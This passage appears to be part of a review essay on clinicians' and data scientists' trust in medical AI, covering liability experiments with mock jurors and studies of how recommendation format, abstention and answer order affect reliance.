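Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 British professionals, mostly GPs, about a tool to help choose treatment for patients with several long-term conditions. Fifteen were unsure what AI is. One GP said he wouldn't double-check the tool's advice because he assumed it had been properly approved. Six, typically those who had done research with GPs' records, worried that the records are too inconsistent for an AI to learn from. Their technical knowledge seems to have given them a specific reason for doubt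 that their colleagues lacked.

Clinicians can also learn how AI fails by using it. One of the Finnish doctors said that a tool's performance became unacceptable when an image had several subtle abnormalities or was unlike its training images. The doctor also said that AI tools never perform as well in practice as their marketing promises. The doctor had learned this without the explanation a data scientist could give for why it happens.

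Data scientists may in turn misjudge what a failure would do to a patient. One supported automatic monitoring in intensive care because, even if it sometimes failed, "it's not that patients will die from this". An intensive-care nurse might well disagree. Data scientists can use their technical expertise to estimate how often a monitor will miss a falling blood pressure, but they need domain expertise to know how long the patient can survive it.

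### Whether technical knowledge lowers trust

If knowing about failures makes people cautious, those who know more about AI should trust it less. Survey results on this are mixed. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) compared doctors who use AI for diagnosis with doctors who rely on human expertise alone in an experiment with 1,762 US adults. Participants trusted their doctor less when they learned that the doctor used AI, and those who called themselves very knowledgeable about AI trusted AI-assisted diagnosis least, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers who know a lot about AI are less trusting*.

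EMARKETER concludes that people become more sceptical as they learn about AI's risks. But the researchers could randomise only what people read about the doctor, not how much they knew about AI. Knowledge and scepticism may instead be linked because people who already distrust AI read more about it, or because people who know more about AI differ in age or education.

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 77% of the 211 patients who described themselves as AI experts were confident that AI would improve healthcare, compared with 49% of all patients. These self-described experts were also more likely to trust AI for information about their own diagnosis. Both differences remained after adjusting for other characteristics.

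The two surveys' results may conflict partly because they asked different questions. Someone can expect AI to improve healthcare and still trust her doctor less for using it today. Both surveys also relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, and in Wheeler and colleagues' survey those ratings did not predict how much people wanted to automate.

A University of South Australia study of nearly 2,000 people in 20 countries suggests that the effect of statistical literacy on trust in algorithms depends on the stakes. MedBound Times' *‘Hey Siri, Choose My Medical Expert.’* reports that people with better statistical literacy trusted algorithms more than others did for low-stakes choices such as music, but less for high-stakes ones such as healthcare. Those with poor statistical literacy trusted algorithms about equally for both. Knowledge may therefore help people recognize when an error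 matters.

The data scientists in the intensive-care study partly fit this pattern. All of them supported AI for writing records, and only about half supported it for diagnosis. But 92% supported it for prescribing, where a mistake can kill, so the stakes can't be the whole explanation.

Technical knowledge may affect how people check AI's work more than how much they say they trust it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists use the same AI agent on a non-medical data-science task. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left.

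With a single instruction, the agent tended to produce a convincing but worthless model. It used some of the data to invent a label for people likely to leave, for instance by marking everyone who worked long hours, and then predicted that label from the same data. The resulting accuracy of 90% or more was not evidence that the model could predict who would leave. Eleven of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model had made this mistake, known as label leakage.

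Experts more often split the problem into parts, steered the agent and questioned its assumptions, while novices more often handed over important decisions and then struggled to judge the result. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Because they worked more carefully, the experts finished less, which might be unacceptable in an emergency department.

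Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and found the work less taxing, but their work was no better. Their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated. Ma and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses to test, since 20 people are too few to separate the effects of expertise and trust. If the same is true in medicine, asking data scientists how much they trust a diagnostic AI would be a poor way to predict how carefully they would check it.

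### Knowing what the records leave out

Clinicians, by contrast, are cautious because they know things about patients that no model receives. Cooper and colleagues asked their 20 professionals how they would choose an antidepressant for an imaginary patient with depression and several other conditions. (The nurses and pharmacists discussed blood pressure or diabetes drugs instead.) The professionals said that such decisions depend on things like family support, language and housing. Half of them said that experienced clinicians learn to pick up cues in a way that AI couldn't replicate. One GP said that she can tell from a patient's first words on the phone whether their depression has improved.

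Data scientists tended to emphasise the opposite problem, that clinicians have too much data to interpret. One compared monitoring a patient to forecasting the weather, where a computer can combine far more measurements than a person. Both arguments can be right about different tasks. Sensors record most of what matters in monitoring, but much of what matters in a conversation about depression may never be recorded. Both groups favoured the most automation for monitoring and none for interacting with patients, which fits this difference.

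Clinicians' extra knowledge doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study were only slightly more accurate when they saw a patient's history. The GP may be right about her patient's voice, or she may remember only the times she was right. Neither set of interviews tested this. Software could also acquire some of the missing information, for example from recordings of consultations, which would weaken the argument against automation.

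### What clinicians want to keep

Bienefeld and colleagues contrast the data scientists' worry about doctors' professional identity with the clinicians' concern for patients. The clinicians did seem unconcerned about losing status over diagnosis. But one nurse, discussing patient care, said she had chosen the profession for the human contact and that it would be "incredibly hard" for her if the job came down to operating an AI. She was talking about what makes her work worth doing as well as what is good for patients.

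Clinicians' attachment to their professional identity can also make them want more automation. One clinician hoped AI would give her time to talk to patients and their relatives. A senior physician, who had watched junior doctors stay for hours after their shifts to finish paperwork, asked whether all those years of medical school had been for "office work". These comments roughly fit the idea that professional identity pushes clinicians towards AI for records and away from it for care, because they value some parts of their job and resent others.

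In Cooper and colleagues' interviews, GPs took particular pride in knowing when to depart from guidelines. This may help explain why 16 of the 20 professionals insisted that an experienced clinician should oversee any decision based on the AI's advice. One GP said she never wanted to become "a servant of an AI". An experienced GP could have good reasons for both pride and concern about safety, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. One Finnish doctor was more critical, describing some colleagues as protective of their roles.

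Data scientists also have professional interests, since their careers depend on people using what they build. This makes it more notable that nearly half of them opposed AI in diagnosis, although professors have less to gain from sales than company employees do.

### Sicker patients, less trust

Individual clinicians' views on how much AI should do also depend on how ill the patient is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. The survey asked whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient.

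| Patient | Clinicians who would trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |

The same people answered about all four patients, so differences between trusting and distrustful clinicians can't explain the drop. The three lower figures did not differ significantly from one another. Trust therefore seems to fall once a patient stops being stable, rather than declining steadily with severity. Darla and colleagues think clinicians see decisions about sicker patients as needing more human judgement. Errors also do more harm in these patients, and there is less time to notice and correct them.

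The survey asked about hypothetical patients, and 35 of the 57 clinicians had never used AI in their clinical work. In a smaller part of the study, five clinicians discussed a man with septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were sceptical about using AI for the routine first steps, such as giving fluids, but more open to it for later, more complicated decisions, such as choosing a drug to raise his blood pressure. This seems to contradict the survey, perhaps because clinicians want help most with decisions they find hard. In the survey, 30 people wanted AI to help manage ventilators, which keep very sick patients breathing, but only 25 trusted AI with critically ill patients.

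Severity may therefore explain some of the disagreement between the two professions. Most of the data scientists chose full automation for monitoring in intensive care, where nearly every patient is very sick. Clinicians there liked the idea too, but only if the system was so reliable that they wouldn't have to supervise it. One nurse said that with existing systems she still had to do the monitoring herself, which left her less time for her patients.

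### How blame pushes clinicians both ways

Most people in both groups think clinicians should be responsible for the final decision. Some see this as a reason to limit AI. One data scientist said AI would never be ready to prescribe without a human, simply because it takes no legal liability. One of the British GPs said he would feel comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for its mistakes.

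However, once a hospital installs an AI, the fear of blame can push doctors towards its advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, they decided whether a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain was liable.

| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
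|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors saw how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors judged the radiologist's mistake more harshly when the AI had been right, even though the mistake was the same every time. Learning the AI's error rate made them more lenient, perhaps because they had assumed that an AI seldom makes mistakes.

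A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's workflow also matters. Its 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly marked the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion.

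Of the 142 people who heard about a single reading, 106 (about 75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who heard about two readings. The share was 22 percentage points higher after a single reading, a relative increase of about 41%, although Penn State describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient in that case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the result for two readings was close to the earlier result for a radiologist without AI.

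AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward careful judgement and see reading a scan only once as passive deference to the AI. The deference explanation is odd because the radiologist had overruled the AI. Jurors may instead have thought that a radiologist who had already read the scan without the AI had a better reason to disagree with it.

Results from the first experiment show how the same law could encourage or discourage the use of AI. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten bleeds, every patient sues, and she loses at the rate that jurors in the experiment sided with the patient. She would lose 5.6 cases on average. Now suppose she uses an AI that flags six of the ten bleeds.

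| What she does with the six correct flags | Bleeds still missed | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts four | 6 | 2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.50 = 3.5 |
| Accepts one | 9 | 5 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.50 = 5.75 |
| Accepts none | 10 | 6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.50 = 6.5 |

The AI lowers the radiologist's legal risk if she accepts at least two of the flags and raises it if she accepts fewer. So a radiologist who expects to disagree with many of the AI's flags has a reason not to use it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, which would give a patient's lawyer evidence of every flag she overruled. If the hospital requires her to use the AI, she has a reason to accept its flags, even ones she thinks are wrong. A stroke patient may not receive a drug he needs if she accepts a false flag on his scan, but that harm would probably be harder to trace to her.

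The choice of treatment shows a similar pattern. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while lay jurors usually decide such cases in the United States.

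All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the AI when it recommended the standard dose. But a doctor who does this also departs from normal practice, so the AI's effect is clearer when comparing doctors who gave the same nonstandard dose with its support or against its advice. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, US laypeople rated the doctor 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 against its advice. The difference was about three-quarters of a point for German physicians, and there was hardly any for German laypeople. Support from an AI can therefore protect a doctor who does something unusual, at least with some of the people who would judge her.

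Tacconelli and colleagues also report that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were statistically equivalent. For US laypeople, the data rule out all but a small difference. For German physicians, accepting could still have an advantage of up to 0.67 points, nearly as large as the 0.72-point advantage they gave to accepting standard advice. The study included too few physicians to conclude that they would treat the two choices alike.

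These results count against the common fear that courts will punish doctors for following AI. But unlike real jurors, the participants didn't hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with one another. Clinicians may also not know about the research. Three of the British professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation, while two thought AI could help them justify their decisions.

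### Facts and responsibility

Some disagreements between clinicians and data scientists are about facts, and evidence could settle them. A hospital can test whether its software allows for patients who are well despite unusually low blood pressure, or whether it makes more mistakes with patients from a minority group. The nurse who fears standardised treatment and the data scientist who fears bias would both have reason to change their minds if the results were good enough.

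Evidence about accuracy can't settle who should be responsible for harm. Suppose a data scientist and a family doctor agree that, among 1,000 melanomas, the software would miss 10 and the doctor would miss 20. The data scientist wants the software to decide alone because it would miss fewer cancers. But the doctor could still refuse if the law would hold him responsible for 10 mistakes he had no chance to prevent.

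One way to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement would be to ask people what they would choose if somebody else were liable. The GP who wanted the company to accept liability has more or less answered already, and better software alone wouldn't satisfy him. A doctor who still said no must have another objection, such as the accuracy figures or the loss of contact with patients. None of these studies seems to have asked both professions this question.

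Clinicians themselves are divided about responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the first is a prediction and the second a preference. In Finland, most of the AI experts and doctors agreed that the clinician is responsible for the final decision, but some AI experts added that responsibility may return to the developer if nobody has taught clinicians what a tool is for. One of the doctors had experienced something similar when a company supplied AI software for processing MRI scans and left the hospital to test and introduce it without support.

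Bienefeld and colleagues argue that responsibility should go with control. If clinicians are responsible for the results, they need to be able to interpret the AI's output and change what it does. If they can't, legal responsibility should move to someone else, such as the company that made the AI. This would address the doctor's complaint in the melanoma example, but it would also give the company a reason to limit what its software does, or to have it flag every doubtful mole so that it misses fewer melanomas.

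When people ask whether an AI is reliable enough, they can easily confuse questions of fact with questions of responsibility. The data scientist who accepted that automatic monitoring would sometimes fail was comparing it with the monitoring patients get now. The nurse who wanted a system she didn't have to supervise was thinking about what she would have to do when it failed. Even if they agreed on how often the monitor misses an emergency, they could still disagree about whether it is reliable enough, because the nurse would be at the bedside when it missed one.

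## How the form and timing of support change reliance

A hospital can change how much its doctors rely on an AI by changing what they see (the evidence or a conclusion), when they see it (before or after they decide for themselves), and how often (in every case or only some). Researchers have tested most of these choices, usually by giving clinicians written cases, and several results were the opposite of what designers expected.

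### Information or a recommendation

Designers who worry about overreliance often suggest giving doctors information instead of a recommendation, so that they have no verdict to copy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in emergency care for injured children. Thirty-five clinicians, nearly all surgeons or physicians, listened to reports of 12 past cases and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had 30 seconds after it ended to decide.

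In three cases, the clinicians had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the child's injuries and vital signs as the speaker reported them and highlighted anything abnormal. In the other six, the same display added a recommendation about each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when AI provided both information and recommendations as with no AI. Information alone made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). But the two kinds of AI support did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendations caused the improvement.

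The timing of the answers also casts doubt on the benefit of the recommendations. Most clinicians answered while the report was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. In the cases with recommendations, 64% of these early answers were right, compared with 55% in the cases with information alone, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. The 64% excludes early answers that clinicians later corrected, which raises the figure, but there were only 16 of these. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore be due to chance or to differences between the cases.

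Clinicians who had answered before seeing the AI's recommendation rarely changed their minds. They corrected 15 of 66 mistakes when the AI was right, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 0.23, and kept 29 of 31 right answers when it was wrong, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0.94. In about a third of the decisions, clinicians had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. An AI that waits for all the evidence may be too late to help in an emergency, but one that advises earlier will have less evidence.

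A much smaller study looked at whether less automation suits experts better than novices. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) asked 11 physicians and 10 medical students to diagnose and treat forearm fractures in children. The study compared two systems, both of which were sometimes wrong. One recommended a diagnosis and a treatment and gave reasons. The other, less automated system let users propose their own answers and gave feedback on each.

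According to the paper's summary, only novices tended to over-rely on the less automated system. This is plausible, because someone who knows little about fractures may not think of the right diagnosis to test. But the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and de Vries and colleagues rejected all their hypotheses. The note under their table of results also contradicts itself about which system a positive score favours. Since the novices were medical students, we couldn't conclude much about patients even if the difference were real.

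### Answers the software fills in

Software can also fill in its answers in advance, so that the user only has to approve or correct them. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of this design. Its participants, 18 senior medical students and recent graduates, had to mark every medical term in doctors' notes and match it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. This requires medical knowledge because doctors use so many abbreviations, such as "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve).

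In the first stage, participants marked each term themselves, and some then saw ten suggested labels for it. When the software couldn't find the right label, these participants searched for a better one more than 80% of the time. The researchers also deleted the right label from some lists where it would normally have appeared. Participants searched in only 73% of these cases, and they correctly marked and labelled 53% of the terms, compared with 76% for participants whose lists hadn't been altered or who had no suggestions. Participants who saw suggestions had learned where the software tended to fail, and were less careful where they expected it to be right.

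In the second stage, the software marked and labelled many of the terms in advance. Participants still corrected wrong labels, but they accepted more terms that shouldn't have been marked and added fewer of their own. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had been thorough. Each group had only three to five people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The missing terms are the more worrying result, because someone correcting a list may not think about what isn't on it. If software fills in a patient's medical problems before an appointment, the doctor may delete a wrong diagnosis but overlook one the software left out. RAIR and RSR would not measure this kind of error, because the doctor had no answer of her own before seeing the software's list.

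### One recommendation or several options

Another way to make advice less directive is to offer several options, or to list only the ones to avoid. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs with a single recommendation. Doctors treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

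The researchers first tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated that its recommendations were better overall than what the patients' doctors had done, but no better in some kinds of complex case. They then gave 228 intensive-care physicians four to six complex cases each, with AI advice in all but one. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment, and the table shows how often physicians chose one of the top-rated treatments.

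| What physicians saw | Top-rated treatment chosen | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation, although the researchers had expected the less directive designs to protect them from bad advice. The single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. None of the three designs was significantly better than no AI, though the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077).

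Physicians who received one recommendation did far better than if they had copied it, partly because they adapted it. For example, if the AI recommended more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the physician might give the fluid but add a vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues call such a plan "adjacent" because it differs from the recommendation by one step in either fluid or vasopressors. Physicians chose adjacent plans more often with AI than without it when the advice was poor (38.8% against 25.5%), but less often when it was good (21.3% against 48.7%).

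If researchers recorded only whether physicians accepted the advice, they would count all the adjacent plans as rejections and conclude that the AI had no influence on them. Any measure of reliance that classifies advice only as accepted or rejected has this problem.

The evidence for adaptation is only suggestive. The increase in adjacent plans after poor advice was not significant (p = 0.09), although the difference between poor and good advice was. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely than distant ones to be top-rated, but this partly reflects where the best treatments happened to be. Physicians also overrelied on the AI to some extent. They chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they worked alone. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

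A single recommendation may work better because it is easy to compare with the physician's own plan. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Physicians shown several options were more likely to complain of confusion. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." These are few comments from a large group, so they are only weak evidence for this explanation. The list of options to avoid had a clearer drawback, because when it wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose them only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI.

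### When the AI stays silent

If wrong advice does harm, an AI could withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. Engineers call this selective prediction, or abstention, and usually estimate its benefits by assuming that a person who gets no advice will decide as she would have without an AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. They reviewed cases of patients who were struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these. Each condition needs its own treatment, so clinicians made three decisions about each patient. They all began with three cases without AI. In six further cases, half of them saw all of the AI's predictions, while the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place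 of its wrong predictions.

The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong and a few for which the researchers withheld a correct prediction to make the system less perfect.

| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Treated without needing it | Left untreated despite needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
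| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI abstained instead of showing a wrong prediction, clinicians no longer gave the unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but they still missed treatments that patients needed. Out of every 100 needed treatments, they missed 31 without AI, 42 when the AI abstained, and about as many when they saw its wrong predictions. A hospital that already shows every prediction would therefore probably not miss more treatments by hiding the wrong ones, but a hospital without AI might miss more if it introduced one that abstains. Jabbour and colleagues point out that, for these patients, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

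The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the condition was present, but some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent. The AI's remaining predictions may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. A doctor who sees that heart failure is "likely" and that the model defers on pneumonia may treat only the heart failure. Since the cases without AI always came first, the clinicians may have been more tired when they reached the cases with AI.

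The problem seemed smaller for clinicians who had used decision-support software before. When the AI abstained, their rate of missed treatments was only two percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for the others. This might mean clinicians learn to interpret an AI's abstention. But the researchers didn't test the difference for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

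Abstention would probably work less well in a real hospital. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real AI can only hide its low-confidence predictions and will still show mistakes made with high confidence. The result also complicates Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to send some X-rays to a radiologist without the AI's prediction. A radiologist who knows that an AI's prediction is being hidden from her may read the X-ray differently than she would if there were no AI.

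An AI's silence on some decisions can also affect how people treat its later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people recruited online made eight personal finance decisions. The researchers told some of them that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it gave this group no advice on two decisions in the middle of the series. The others received advice on every decision. The researchers then measured how often each group accepted the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

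Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, 53.3% accepted this later advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower after abstention (68.1% against 73.4%), but this difference could be due to chance. The effect of abstention varied with how much people thought they knew, but not with how accurate they were.

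The self-described experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the series but only 41% of the time later, even though all the advice was good. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that receiving no advice spared the experts the effort of comparing each recommendation with their own answer. These participants did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

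If doctors react similarly, they might use more of the good advice from an AI that interrupts them less often. This could help dermatologists like those described earlier, who corrected only a tenth of their mistakes when the AI was right. But the participants in this experiment were making financial decisions. The AI also never gave them bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether silence makes people better at telling good advice from bad or just more willing to accept any advice.

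### Who answers first

Many researchers recommend that doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so that they can compare the two. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford-led trial that directly tested the effect of this order. The researchers gave 70 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's.

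In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and could revise the answers after reading its response. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

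The physicians in the second group scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

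This result doesn't settle whether physicians should see the AI's answer first. The AI was better at these cases than the physicians were, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The trial doesn't show what would happen with an AI that was often wrong. The groups also differed in more than the order, because physicians who answered first automatically saw a comparison of their reasoning with the AI's, while the others had to ask for it. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

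Answering first also had an unexpected disadvantage, because the AI's answer was no longer independent of the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the AI to disregard the physician's answer. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may see the AI repeat her own mistake and become more confident in it. Software could avoid this by completing its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer and showing the analysis only after she has answered, but the trial didn't test this.

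Whether a hospital should require a first judgement depends on what the requirement does to reliance. According to earlier studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review, people who must answer first accept less of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the requirement lowers the rate at which someone switches to the AI's answer by the same amount, *k*, in both cases. From the earlier formula for the gain from advice, it follows that:

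change in accuracy = *k* × (person's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

The layperson in the earlier example was right 60% of the time and the AI 85%. If having to make a first judgement led her to switch 20 percentage points less often, her accuracy would fall by five points (0.2 × 25). With the AI that was right only 55% of the time, her accuracy would rise by one point. If the AI is more accurate than its users, requiring a first judgement will lower their accuracy unless it also makes them better at choosing which advice to reject.

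A hospital might still accept a small loss of accuracy to have doctors make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Doctors who always see the AI's answer first may lose the ability to diagnose without it, and the hospital would have no record of what they would have decided alone. In the stroke case described earlier, jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. However, answering first may not be enough to maintain a skill. In a study of nutrition decisions that Mastrianni and colleagues cite, people learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, but learned nothing when it gave a recommendation after they had decided.

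In an emergency, clinicians may also not have time to give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. One of the reviewed studies found that, under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation before answering were faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurate. Its participants were not experts, though, and the trauma experiment suggests that experienced clinicians will often have decided before they see the recommendation.

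### Which form suits whom

A single recommendation shown next to the evidence for it seems to be the best starting point for clinicians. It did at least as well as the less directive designs in both the trauma and the sepsis experiments. Clinicians can compare it with their own plan and adapt it, as some of the sepsis physicians did. If the AI is no more accurate than they are, they should also give their own answer before seeing the AI's. When the main danger is that the software might leave something out, such as a problem missing from a patient's problem list, it would make sense for clinicians to search the record before they see the list, though none of these experiments tested this.

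Laypeople probably need a recommendation even more than clinicians do. If an app tells the woman with the mole only that it has grown by a millimetre, she still doesn't know whether that is dangerous. A list of possible conditions leaves her with a similar problem, as it did for the chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' trial. The app would help her most by telling her what to do next.

Abstention is riskier for her than for a doctor, who can examine the mole himself, because a patient may assume that no warning means no danger. If her app can't assess a photograph, it should therefore tell her so and advise her to see a doctor. Requiring her to judge the mole first would probably protect her less than it would protect a dermatologist, because she has little knowledge to defend her answer with. Xu and colleagues also found no clear effect of the order on how often laypeople deferred.

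These recommendations for laypeople are mostly inferences, because none of the experiments in this section asked laypeople to make a medical decision or compared them with clinicians. De Vries and colleagues' study came closest to such a comparison, but its novices were medical students. Researchers could fill this gap by giving the same photographs of moles to laypeople, family doctors and dermatologists, and randomly varying the form of the advice within each group.

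### Letting users choose their own level

A hospital or app developer could let users choose how much the AI does, rather than giving everyone the same design, since people differ in what they want and know. This might also reduce underreliance, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they have some control over its output.

The people least able to catch the AI's mistakes may choose the most automation. In the fracture study, medical students' preference for automation averaged 4.40 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.05 for physicians. The study had so few participants that this difference could easily be due to chance. But in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who trusted AI more also wanted more automation, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment, laypeople who trusted it more were more likely to defer to wrong advice.

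Choosing a lot of automation isn't necessarily a mistake for an unskilled person. As the earlier worked example showed, letting the AI decide raises a layperson's accuracy if the AI is good and lowers it if the AI is poor, but she usually can't find out which it is.

People also choose according to how skilled they think they are. In Wolczynski and colleagues' study, participants' responses to abstention depended on their perceived expertise, not their actual accuracy. Küper and colleagues' more experienced dermatologists followed the AI less, although they were no more accurate than the others. Had they been able to choose the level of automation, they might have picked one that left even more of the AI's good advice unused. Experience with a system may not correct such choices. The students and graduates who worked with pre-filled annotations didn't notice that they were adding fewer of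 their own, so they would have had no reason to ask for less automation.

A hospital could deal with this by letting each doctor choose only among the levels of support at which she has performed well. To find these, it could have her work through past cases with known outcomes at different levels and show her how many serious errors she made at each. An app can't easily test its users like this, but it could let them choose how much explanation they get while always advising them to see a doctor about a suspicious mole. A patient should be able to choose less automation than would be most accurate, because she may value a conversation with her doctor for reasons that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

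None of these experiments let people choose their level of support and then measured how well they did. To test whether people choose levels that help them, researchers could ask all participants which level they prefer, give half of them their choice, assign the other half a level at random, and compare the two halves. They would need to report the results separately for the least skilled participants, because an average could hide harm to them if most people chose well.
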